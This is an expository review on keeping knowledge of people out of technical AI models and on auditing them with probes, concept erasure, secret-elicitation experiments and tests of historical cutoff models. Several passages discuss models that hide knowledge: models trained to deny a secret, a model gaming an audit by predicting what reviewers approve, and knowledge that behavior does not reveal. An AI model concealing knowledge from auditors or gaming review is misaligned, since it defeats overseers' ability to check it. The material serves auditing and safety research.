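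A related experiment shows how much of a missing skill a model can recover from the rest of its training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check (under attack). They then tested the models on pairs of positions with a king in check, where the only legal moves are those that end the attack. Each pair used the same two moves, but the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The smallest model preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest did so in 78%. A model that ignored the position would have scored zero, while models trained on ordinary games scored 93–97%.

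Players keep their kings off attacked squares even in games without a check, which probably taught the models part of the rule. In another test, Marosi and Antal also withheld the training signal from related positions, where a careless move would expose the king. This reduced the estimated contribution of the remaining data to the skill by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they withheld random groups of positions. However, models can't always recover a skill from the remaining data. A model of molecules written as text, trained without the signal for closing rings, gave the correct closing symbol a probability of only 0.0004.

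These skills have exact rules, so the numbers don't carry over to knowledge of people, but the direction of the result probably does. Removing a topic should work better if related topics are removed too. In a technical corpus, the topics related to psychology include ergonomics, economics and user interface code.

### Hiding facts from an improving learner

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried that a system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. In 2021 he considered whether withholding information about people would prevent this. A system with no such information could not reuse a model of humans to make those predictions.

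Christiano thought that some information would inevitably leak, because human artifacts show how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them. For example, building plans with separate sheets for plumbing and wiring show how engineers divide up a building. This knowledge would help a model predict human answers but might not help it answer honestly, so even partial leakage could favor the wrong behavior. He conceded that moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him quite uncomfortable.

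The same failure can happen in a second way, even if the rest of the corpus is clean. To train a system to answer questions, developers have to show it questions with acceptable answers. Christiano argued that these already contain enough information to infer how people understand the world. For example, if they pair sensor readings from bridges with an engineer's verdict on each, the system can learn what an engineer would conclude from the readings, including where the engineer would be wrong. This objection is weaker for a system that only proves formal theorems, because it never has to translate its results into human terms.

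He also objected more generally to safety that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He compared it to security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Cryptographers usually prefer to publish the method and hide only a randomly chosen key, which they can replace if it leaks. Developers can't replace human psychology if facts about it leak, and those facts are related, so one leaked fact makes others easier to guess.

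The comparison applies only to a corpus that still contains faint evidence about people, since a better learner will extract more of it. Data that meets Dalrymple's condition contains no such evidence. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if an AI had a good model of people, but he granted that hiding information defeats the arguments for pessimism he had been considering. He could imagine returning to hiding information if the other approaches failed.

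### Mathematics textbooks without the world

A different doubt is whether knowledge of the world would matter. It came up in an exchange about textbooks in the comments on *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024), which argues that AI systems able to automate large scientific projects would by default pursue harmful goals. A commenter objected that a chess program can search very hard for good moves without ever considering anything outside the game, and that scientific work could be similar.

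Barnett replied that even mathematics textbooks contain substantial information about the world, because people write them and explain ideas with everyday examples and analogies. He agreed that training only on textbooks, with the obvious references removed, would probably make an AI more limited to its domain. He was less sure that such an AI could do much useful work.

The commenter answered that knowing about the world is different from having goals in it. If developers train a system only to play chess well, thoughts about anything else waste its resources, so training selects against them however large the system is. The commenter expected the same of mathematics, unless it concerned the real world or the AI itself. Gillen accepted this for chess and formal proofs, but pointed out that developers can define success for a cancer treatment or a fusion rocket only by what happens when people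 use it. The commenter thought that a simplified simulation could define success for a machine, provided the simulation left out matters such as political opposition to building the machine.

Karvonen's experiment helps settle part of this dispute. Estimating a human player's skill may not help the commenter's chess system much, because it is trained to win, but it did help Karvonen's model, which was trained to predict the moves people had made. A model trained to predict textbooks also benefits from anticipating which exercise an author will set next. A model that receives only the theorems, and is trained to find proofs that a checker accepts, has much less to gain from modeling the authors. Barnett is right about what stripped textbooks contain, but how much of it a model learns depends partly on the training objective.

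### What arrives after training

The third premise fails as soon as someone uses the system. Suppose a user writes, "Make this bracket cheaper. The customer won't pay for titanium, and my boss wants drawings by Friday." A model that understands English can infer that there are customers, that they limit what they will pay, and that the user reports to someone else. *RedacBench* (2026) lists sensitive user data in prompts, including data added by document-retrieval systems, as one of the main privacy risks of language models. The filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues likewise answered well about the topic missing from their training data once the prompt explained it.

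Tools can reveal information about people even when the user is careful not to. An engineering system might look up prices, open a folder named after an employee or receive an error message with instructions to contact the administrator. If it requests laboratory measurements and the results never arrive on Saturdays or Sundays, it can infer that whoever does the work follows a seven-day cycle. Developers can remove names and time stamps from tool outputs, but if the system needs real measurements, their arrival times can still reveal this pattern.

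Feedback is harder to clean because people give it to show the system what they accept. If an engineer rejects three sound designs and approves a fourth that looks more familiar, the system can learn about the engineer's taste. What it learns in one session lasts only as long as it keeps the conversation, but this information accumulates if the system saves notes between sessions or developers train the next version on its logs.

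Such training may need little data. Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion parameters on web text that contained 3% of the usual amount of code in Rust, a programming language. When they restored the ordinary data, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. A model trained only on formal proofs would probably learn about people more slowly, because it would have less related text to build on.

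One countermeasure is to clean the prompts in the same way as the training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose developers replace the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training. When someone uses the model, a program makes the same replacements in the question and any supporting documents, then restores the names in the answer. The aim is for the model to work from the evidence it receives, with little stored knowledge. However, the bracket request contains no names, so this method would leave the customer, the boss and the deadline in the prompt.

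More thorough cleaning conflicts with the most ambitious uses of AI. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI doing novel science on the scale of curing cancer would have to learn new facts and skills as it worked, because nobody can predict the obstacles. Its developers therefore couldn't specify beforehand everything it would need to read. A theorem prover could come much closer to satisfying the third premise, because it can receive a formal statement, return a formal proof and then be reset. Even then, the choice of statements reveals something about what people want to know.

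## Testing for human modeling with probes on a model's internals

Karvonen used a probe to distinguish strong chess players from weak ones, based on the activations of a model trained only on chess moves. An auditor could similarly probe a model trained on a technical corpus for information about the people behind the data. Probes are easy to build, but their scores are hard to interpret because a probe can succeed even when the model has learned nothing about people, or fail when it has learned a lot.

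### Building a probe

Suppose a developer has trained a model on molecules written as lines of text, without author names, and has kept a separate list of which laboratory made each molecule. To find out whether the model distinguishes the laboratories, an auditor would take these steps.

1. Collect activations. The auditor runs the model on 50,000 molecules from 100 laboratories. At a chosen layer, the model turns each character into a list of, say, 512 numbers. The auditor averages these lists over the molecule and saves the result, $h$. The model itself doesn't change.
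2. Attach labels. Each saved list gets the name of the laboratory that made the molecule.
3. Train a small classifier. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*, which gives each laboratory a score by adding up the 512 numbers with different weights. It then turns the scores into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. Here $W$ and $b$ hold about 51,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the model has.
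4. Test it on held-out molecules, using a scaffold split to keep near-copies out of the test set.
5. Repeat this for the other layers, because information can become readable at different depths. In Karvonen's model with 8 layers, the position of the pieces was clearest at layer 6, while the players' skill was clearest at the last layer. An auditor who reports only the best layer should choose it on a separate set of molecules, so that the choice doesn't inflate the score.

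For formal proofs, the label could be the author. Using theorems that several people have proved would help, because the probe then couldn't identify the author from the subject of the proof.

Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a model would spoil an audit by predicting what people will approve of, which takes much more than recognizing a laboratory. A probe could test for this ability more directly. The auditor would collect flawed designs, some that reviewers caught and some that they passed, and train a probe on the model's activations to predict which ones reviewers passed. If the activations predict this much better than the designs themselves do, the model may represent something about what reviewers notice. It may instead represent only how complicated a flaw is, so the auditor should compare flaws of similar complexity.

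### What a positive result needs

Suppose the probe identifies the right laboratory for 30% of the test molecules, when guessing would be right 1% of the time. Information in the molecules themselves could explain all of that accuracy, since Blevins and Quigley's classifier often identified authors from structure alone. A probe would do about as well on a model that just copied its input into its activations. The auditor should therefore train the same kind of classifier on the raw input and count only how much better the probe does.

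Even that difference could arise without human modeling. A chemistry model may compute the size of a molecule's rings because ring size affects the molecule's chemistry, and this would make it easier for a probe to identify a chemist who specializes in large rings. Comparing molecules that different laboratories made for the same protein would remove some of this overlap between chemistry and chemist, but probably not all of it.

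The probe may also have memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. Then they made a *control task* by giving every word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

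| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can learn almost anything from the activations, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo.

In a control task for molecules, the auditor has to assign random laboratories to something that appears in both the training and test sets, such as the target protein. If the auditor assigned them to scaffolds instead, the probe would score at chance however much it could memorize, because no test scaffold appears in its training data. High accuracy on the protein control would mean that the probe could be identifying the protein and memorizing which laboratory works on it.

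A stricter control would shuffle the laboratory labels among each protein's molecules, keeping that protein's real mix of laboratories. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an equivalent control for probes that predict whether a language model will succeed on a question. Those probes could score well just by recognizing a state's position and learning how often that position leads to success, so the control shuffles the labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

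*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because real words can change their part of speech, as "love" does, while a control word always keeps the same tag. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read from a model with random parameters. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the model, so selectivity is hard to interpret as a measure of the probe alone. High selectivity doesn't prove much by itself, though low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a result. Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probes.

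An untrained network of the same design gives another baseline, because even random parameters mix the input in ways that a probe can use. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating, and its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Even the untrained network's probe got that close because most players in the data had similar ratings. He then switched to separating clearly weak players from clearly strong ones, where training the network made a larger difference. The best probe for the contents of each square on the board was right 99.6% of the time on the trained model and 74.7% on the untrained one.

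All these comparisons concern what the activations contain. To find out whether the model uses that information, the auditor has to change the activations and watch the output. Karvonen did this for the board. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the record of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's next moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%, but it also blurred the model's representation of other pieces.

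In the molecule model, an auditor could push the activations toward one laboratory and see whether the model starts to predict that laboratory's favorite groups of atoms. A push of the same size in a random direction would show how much of the change could come from any disturbance of that size.

A model can contain information that its behavior doesn't reveal. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as input and predicts that player's move, including mistakes. The study used positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, and probed for 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating, although the model found the best move 14% of the time in the lowest rating band and 89% in the highest band compared.

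When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the model found the best move 83% of the time at the lowest ratings. An auditor who finds information about people that a model doesn't use shouldn't dismiss it, because a little more training might make the model use it.

### When the probe finds nothing

A failed probe shows that this particular kind of classifier couldn't extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that depends on who is reading. Let $X$ be the activations, $Y$ the property of interest and $\mathcal V$ the class of probes that the auditor allows. For each probe $f$ in the class, $f[x](y)$ is the probability that it gives to the right answer. The uncertainty that remains with the best probe is

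$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

and the usable information, or *V-information*, is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing the activations:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the probe gets no input and can only predict from the overall frequencies. If $\mathcal V$ includes every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they contain almost no usable information for a reader who can't decode them.

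A linear probe can miss information that a model's activations contain. Suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, are each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a molecule comes from laboratory A when $ab=1$ and from laboratory B when $ab=-1$. Both activations average zero for each laboratory, so the best linear probe assigns each laboratory a probability of one half for every molecule. The probe finds no usable information, although the two activations together determine the laboratory and so contain one bit of information about it.

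If the model's next layer multiplies $a$ by $b$, a linear probe there can read the answer perfectly. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same. An auditor who probed only the earlier layer would have cleared a model that distinguishes the laboratories in the next layer. Further training, or another program that reads the model's output, could also supply the missing multiplication.

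A more powerful probe is the obvious remedy, but it has two drawbacks. The first is that it needs more labeled data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information from a sample. The bound grows with the complexity of the probes and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many labeled molecules.

A more powerful probe also makes the result less informative about the model. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe is then working out the answer itself, and the auditor is testing the data again. Success is therefore most informative with a weak probe, and failure with a strong one. An auditor should try a range of probes and report each one's size and number of training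 examples.

Usable information also makes the comparison with the raw input more precise. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that measures how much one variable adds for a given class of readers who already have another. A reader with the input and unlimited computing power gains nothing from the activations, because they are a function of the input. A reader with limited computing power may gain a lot, and this gain measures how much easier the model's processing has made it to identify the laboratory.

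### Erasing a concept

An auditor can also delete a concept from the activations and see what changes. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for deleting everything a linear probe could use to detect the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula relies on the fact that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

One direction of the proof is short. The usual loss functions for training a predictor are convex, meaning that the loss at an average prediction is never more than the average loss. For a linear predictor, the average prediction over a laboratory's molecules is the prediction at their average activation. The predictor therefore does no better than if every molecule had the average activation for its laboratory. If those averages are all equal, the predictor has nothing to distinguish the laboratories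 by.

To make the averages equal, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the directions that correlate with the concept and undoes the rescaling. For activations $x$ with mean $\mu$, the result is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu),$$

where $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ undoes it and $P$ picks out the directions to remove.

Erasing a concept from a model's internals can show whether the model relies on it. *LEACE* describes deleting part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that used only token frequencies would score 2.66, so the erasure probably damaged more than Pythia's grammar.

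In BERT, an older language model, erasing information about parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, although previous work had found that probes read this information best from earlier layers. The layer where probes read a concept best may therefore be a poor place to look for its effects.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the two laboratories already have the same average activation, so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged, and a reader that multiplies $a$ by $b$ would still identify the laboratory every time. *LEACE* notes that a model trained under such erasure might learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form, which in the worst case could be encrypted.

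In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much nonlinear readers can recover in practice. They used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four vision models' internal representations of celebrity photographs. The table shows the average AUROC for recovering an erased attribute, where 0.5 is chance.

| Reader | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used to fit the eraser | 0.5 |
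| Linear probe, on new people | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.86–0.90 |

The result in the first row follows from the mathematics and doesn't measure how well the erasure works on new data. It shows only that the developer applied the formula correctly, not that the model has no knowledge of people.

He and colleagues found another problem in chest X-rays, where they erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After erasure, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Testing the whole set of images together did not reveal this leak, because the best attack reached only 0.804, less than the diagnosis alone. The erasure also made the diagnosis harder to read with a linear probe,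 lowering the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731.

If a useful property and an unwanted one are correlated, a representation that keeps the useful one linearly readable provably can't hide the unwanted one from a linear reader both overall and within each group. Laboratories and proteins are correlated in this way, so erasing the laboratory from a chemistry model would either weaken what a linear reader can learn about the protein or leave a clue to the laboratory among molecules for the same protein. An auditor should therefore also run the probe separately for each protein.

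### Recovering hidden knowledge

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether an auditor can find knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the game Taboo. Each version gave hints about one secret word, such as "dance", without saying it. The word never appeared in the fine-tuning data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from example hints.

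The researchers read the model's internals with two methods that don't need a trained probe. The *logit lens* applies the model's final step to the activations from an intermediate layer, which shows the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

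| Method | Guesses per attempt | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 1 | 0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5 | 55% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 1 | 95% |

Gemma's internals contained the secret word, but an auditor who only read the hints would have done better. The test also made searching the internals fairly easy, because every secret was a single common noun, the researchers had already found that layer 32 often revealed it, and Gemma had learned all the words before fine-tuning.

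A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), is more relevant to models that learn about their users. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 500 questions that people might ask about their own lives, with answers that suited a user of one gender. The data never stated the gender, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing it. The fine-tuned model used the gender in answering new questions almost as well as a model that had been told it.

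A second language model, acting as the auditor, was told that the secret was the user's gender and had to guess which one. Information from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder generally improved its guesses. The same information from the original Gemma didn't help, which is good evidence that the signal came from fine-tuning. But starting the fine-tuned model's answer with a phrase like "My secret is:" worked better than any internal method and let the auditor name the gender more than 90% of the time.

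In an earlier version of this follow-up, the researchers hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data of the Taboo and gender models. The internal methods worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models because narrow training had filled the activations with traces of the secret. These methods would probably work less well on a technical model that had picked up a little about people from a huge corpus.

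A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret appeared in the activations for only some answers to such questions. An auditor should therefore collect activations from tasks where information about people would help, such as predicting the next step in a textbook, as well as from questions about people.

### Concepts the auditor has no name for

These successes all depended on the auditor knowing what to look for. Karvonen could train a skill probe because the chess website stored a rating for every player. In the Taboo experiment, Gemma had a token for each secret word, and the logit lens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. A model trained on formal proofs might have tokens for "lemma" and "for all" but none for "reader" or "author". It could still represent the people behind its data as, say, a type of source that skips easy steps and often uses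 round numbers.

Research on the board game Othello shows that a linear probe can miss something a model represents clearly if the labels are poorly chosen. Karvonen recounts that researchers first labeled each disc as black or white, and linear probes failed to read the board from an Othello model, though nonlinear ones worked. Later researchers found that the model represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes succeeded with those labels.

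The reason is the same as in the example with two activations. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ if it is Black's turn and $-1$ if it is White's. The disc is black when $mt=1$ and white when $mt=-1$. A linear probe can read $m$ but not the product $mt$. Karvonen avoided the problem in chess by training separate probes for White's moves and Black's. The Othello researchers could discover the right labels because they knew the rules of the game and could check every square. Nobody has a comparable way to check what a proof model might represent about mathematicians.

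Before deleting authors, dates and laboratories from the corpus, a developer can store them in a separate file for the auditor. This makes the search easier by giving the auditor real labels to try, though only for facts that somebody recorded.

The auditor can also work without labels, by looking for sparse autoencoder features that change when the same theorem comes with a proof from a different source. Interpreting these features is the hard part. A language model could describe each one, as in Rathi and Radford's method, but a description based on formal proofs would probably be about mathematics. The language model might describe a feature as "short proofs by induction" when the audited model uses it to recognize one group of authors.

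Testing a probe on a new subject could help. Jiao and colleagues trained concept probes at one chess rating and found that they still worked at other ratings, which suggests that the model stores the concepts in much the same form across ratings. An auditor could train a probe to tell two mathematicians apart using their algebra, then test it on their geometry. If it still worked, the model would probably have a representation of each mathematician that isn't specific to one subject. But that representation might cover only the mathematician's style, and not the fact that they have beliefs or wants. Garrabrant hoped that inspectors could learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, but for a model without human words, inspectors would first need to decide what thinking about people looks like.

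## Testing by questioning the model, with evidence from models cut off at a past date

An auditor who can't interpret a model's internals can still run a *behavioral test*, which assesses what the model knows using only its outputs, either its answers to questions or the probabilities it assigns to different texts. A model may give a wrong or empty answer even when it has the relevant knowledge, so the auditor also has to find out how often the questions would reveal that knowledge.

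The closest working analogue to a model without human traces is a language model trained only on old text. Its developers choose a date, try to exclude everything written later, and then test whether the model knows about later events. Some want a financial forecasting model that can't have read about the outcome, and others want to study the past. These models show how information gets past careful filters and how much of it developers can find by questioning the model. They don't show that developers can exclude traces of people, because old books are full of them.

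### Building a model of 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model meant to contain no information from after 1913. Its corpus holds 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% comes from scanned books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings and scientific papers.

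Scans of old books contain newer text. Libraries add ownership stamps, catalog numbers and notes about donors, and digitization adds web addresses. The team wrote rules to remove these, along with editors' credits and the title-page lines that give publishers and prices.

Luo and colleagues also built a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from the historical corpus. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, 32,000 in this case, so one made from modern text would reveal which words became common later. Developers of a technical model would need the same precaution, because a tokenizer made from web text might well have a token for "customer". Luo and colleagues then trained the model on about 140 billion tokens, or 2.6 passes through the corpus.

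At this point the model could only continue a text. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions with examples written by people today or by a modern language model, and either would bring in modern information. Luo and colleagues therefore restricted the answers. Let $V(p)$ be the set of words in a historical passage $p$, and let $A$ be a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program accepted an answer only if every word in it belonged to

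$$V(p)\cup A,$$

apart from small changes such as different word endings and repaired scanning errors. Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage.

The restriction doesn't cover the questions. For the smaller of two training sets (1,030 examples), Anthropic's Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote most of the questions and people checked them. For the larger set (287,860 examples), TypewriterLM was trained to write questions for given answers, and another language model chose which pairs to keep. Modern models therefore influenced the selection, even though every answer used old words.

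### Measuring surprise

To test the cutoff, Luo and colleagues made HISTORY-EVENT, a list of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 that they took from Wikipedia's timelines. Their first measure is how much an event surprises the model. The model reads a fixed opening phrase followed by a description of the event and its year. The score is

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\ln P(\text{description and year}\mid\text{opening})}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}.$$

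A byte is roughly one letter of English. The factor $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits, and dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

TypewriterLM's cutoff clearly affected its predictions. Before any training on questions, the model scored 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. For a description of 100 letters, the difference is about 37 bits, which means the model gives the later event a probability more than 100 billion times smaller. Llama 3.1, a modern model from Meta, scored slightly lower on recent events than on old ones.

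But an average can't rule out a few leaks. If TypewriterLM scored as well on 1% of the later events as it does on the earlier ones, its average for later events would fall only from 1.604 to 1.600, a change nobody would notice.

Surprise also depends on vocabulary and on the model's overall quality. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) addresses both in its tests of models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. It puts 14 terms from the period and 14 later ones into handwritten sentences in the same old-fashioned style, then scores them with the largest historical model and with Bielik, a modern Polish model.

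| Model | Period terms, bits per byte | Later terms, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Historical model | 0.886 | 3.947 |
| Bielik | 1.390 | 1.263 |

The historical model did better than Bielik on the old terms and much worse on the new ones, whereas a generally worse model would have scored worse on both sets. Subtracting Bielik's gap between the two sets from the historical model's gives $3.061-(-0.127)=3.188$ bits per byte, a measure of the cutoff that doesn't depend on how hard the sentences are.

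Kocur had used some of the later terms to decide which documents to throw out, so the test partly measured the filter. A second set of 14 later words that had never been in the filter, including the Polish for "penicillin" and "helicopter", scored almost the same, at 3.997. An auditor of a technical corpus should likewise test for words other than those the developer deleted.

The corpus that produced this large gap contains text from after the cutoff. Kocur found 90 documents that are certainly too recent, among them 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They make up 0.04% of the corpus, and the true share from that source could be as high as 0.38%. A phrase can also get a low score without the model knowing what it refers to. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900.

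### Measuring recall

The second measure is whether the model can recall the event. Luo and colleagues described each event to the model, asked whether it knew of the event, and asked for an explanation and the year. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, then kept the 1,744 that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, answered correctly. Gemini also scored the answers. *Strict* scoring requires the right year and some correct information beyond the description, while *relaxed* scoring doesn't require the year. A model can pass the relaxed standard by guessing, for example, that a war ended in a treaty, but guesses rarely get the year right as well.

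The table shows the percentage of questions each model passed. A pass on a question about events after the cutoff counts as a leak. "Chat" marks versions that developers trained to answer questions.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
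| TypewriterLM chat, small set (LIMA) | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM chat, large set | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| talkie, untuned | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie chat | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-1900 chat | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best leakage score, but it also failed every strict question about its own period, so it would probably have failed the questions about later events however much modern text it had been trained on. As Luo and colleagues say, the leakage columns are meaningful only for a model that can recall events from before its cutoff.

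### How the leaks got in

The 0.1% in the third row is one question out of 1,168. It may be the question about the International Labour Organization, which that version of TypewriterLM correctly dated to 1919. The team has not found where the model learned this.

They did find likely sources for two other leaks. One TypewriterLM model answered that Czechoslovakia was proclaimed a republic in November 1918. The corpus contained a passage about the new republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. A volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789, describes the act.

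Both volumes passed the date filter because the library's main date for a series can be the year it started, whereas for a book it is the year of printing. The filter read 1789 and accepted a volume from at least 175 years later. It isn't certain that the model's answers came from these volumes, because its date for Czechoslovakia differs from the one in the minerals volume, and the second version of TypewriterLM doesn't exactly reproduce the answer about the Civil Rights Act. Still, by following up two odd answers, the team found a faulty rule that could have let in many volumes. Questioning a model is therefore a good way to find mistakes in a filter, even if it can't prove that none remain.

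The minerals series is also the kind of publication a developer would want in a technical corpus. It gave the political history of Czechoslovakia to explain which territory the country covered. Geologists, engineers and chemists often mention such facts in passing, and a filter that chooses documents by subject would let such documents through.

Filtering by date can also miss later text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in a 1960 edition. Kocur checked almost 4,000 documents against the Internet Archive's records and found 13 that the date field had not flagged, all scans from the Archive's collections of modern editions still in copyright.

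### A model that knew about Roosevelt and passed

Talkie is larger than TypewriterLM, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe filtering the corpus with a classifier that looked for short word sequences from after the cutoff.

The filter missed some documents. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. Levine and colleagues also report that the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. But it had no strict hits on 1,025 questions about later events in Luo and colleagues' test.

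Talkie's incomplete knowledge is part of the explanation. Its answer about Roosevelt put the end of his presidency in 1937, eight years early, and dated two 1933 laws to 1935. Strict scoring would reject a wrong year even if the answer clearly showed that the model had learned about the event. Results also vary between runs. In an earlier run of the same test, talkie gave the right year for the start of the New Deal, but also a doubtful account of a bill to set up an economic council. An auditor should therefore ask each question several times and in several forms, and read the answers that are nearly right.

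### What a result of zero is worth

The rule for sampling filtered documents also works for questions. If a model passes none of $n$ independent questions, the 95% upper limit on the share it would pass is about $3/n$. For talkie's 1,025 questions, that limit is about 0.29%.

That is a limit on correct answers, and talkie often fails to give correct answers about things its corpus covers. An auditor needs to know the test's *sensitivity*, which is the chance that it detects knowledge the model really has. Recall of earlier events can serve as a rough substitute. The chat version of talkie strictly recalled 34.5% of them, so if some later events were covered just as well in its corpus, it should recall about a third of those too. Dividing by this rate gives

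$$\frac{3/1025}{0.345}\approx 0.85\%.$$

If Talkie's corpus covered about nine of the 1,025 later events as well as it covers ordinary history, the test would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. The same calculation gives much weaker limits on such coverage for the other models.

| Model | Strict hits on later events | Limit on the hit rate | Recall of earlier events | Limit after dividing by recall |
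|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie chat | 0 of 1,025 | 0.29% | 34.5% | 0.85% |
| talkie, untuned | 0 of 1,025 | 0.29% | 2.9% | 10% |
| GPT-1900 chat | 0 of 1,246 | 0.24% | 5.6% | 4% |
| TypewriterLM chat, large set | 1 of 1,168 | 0.41% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| TypewriterLM chat, small set (LIMA) | 0 of 1,168 | 0.26% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0 of 1,252 | 0.24% | 0.2% | None |

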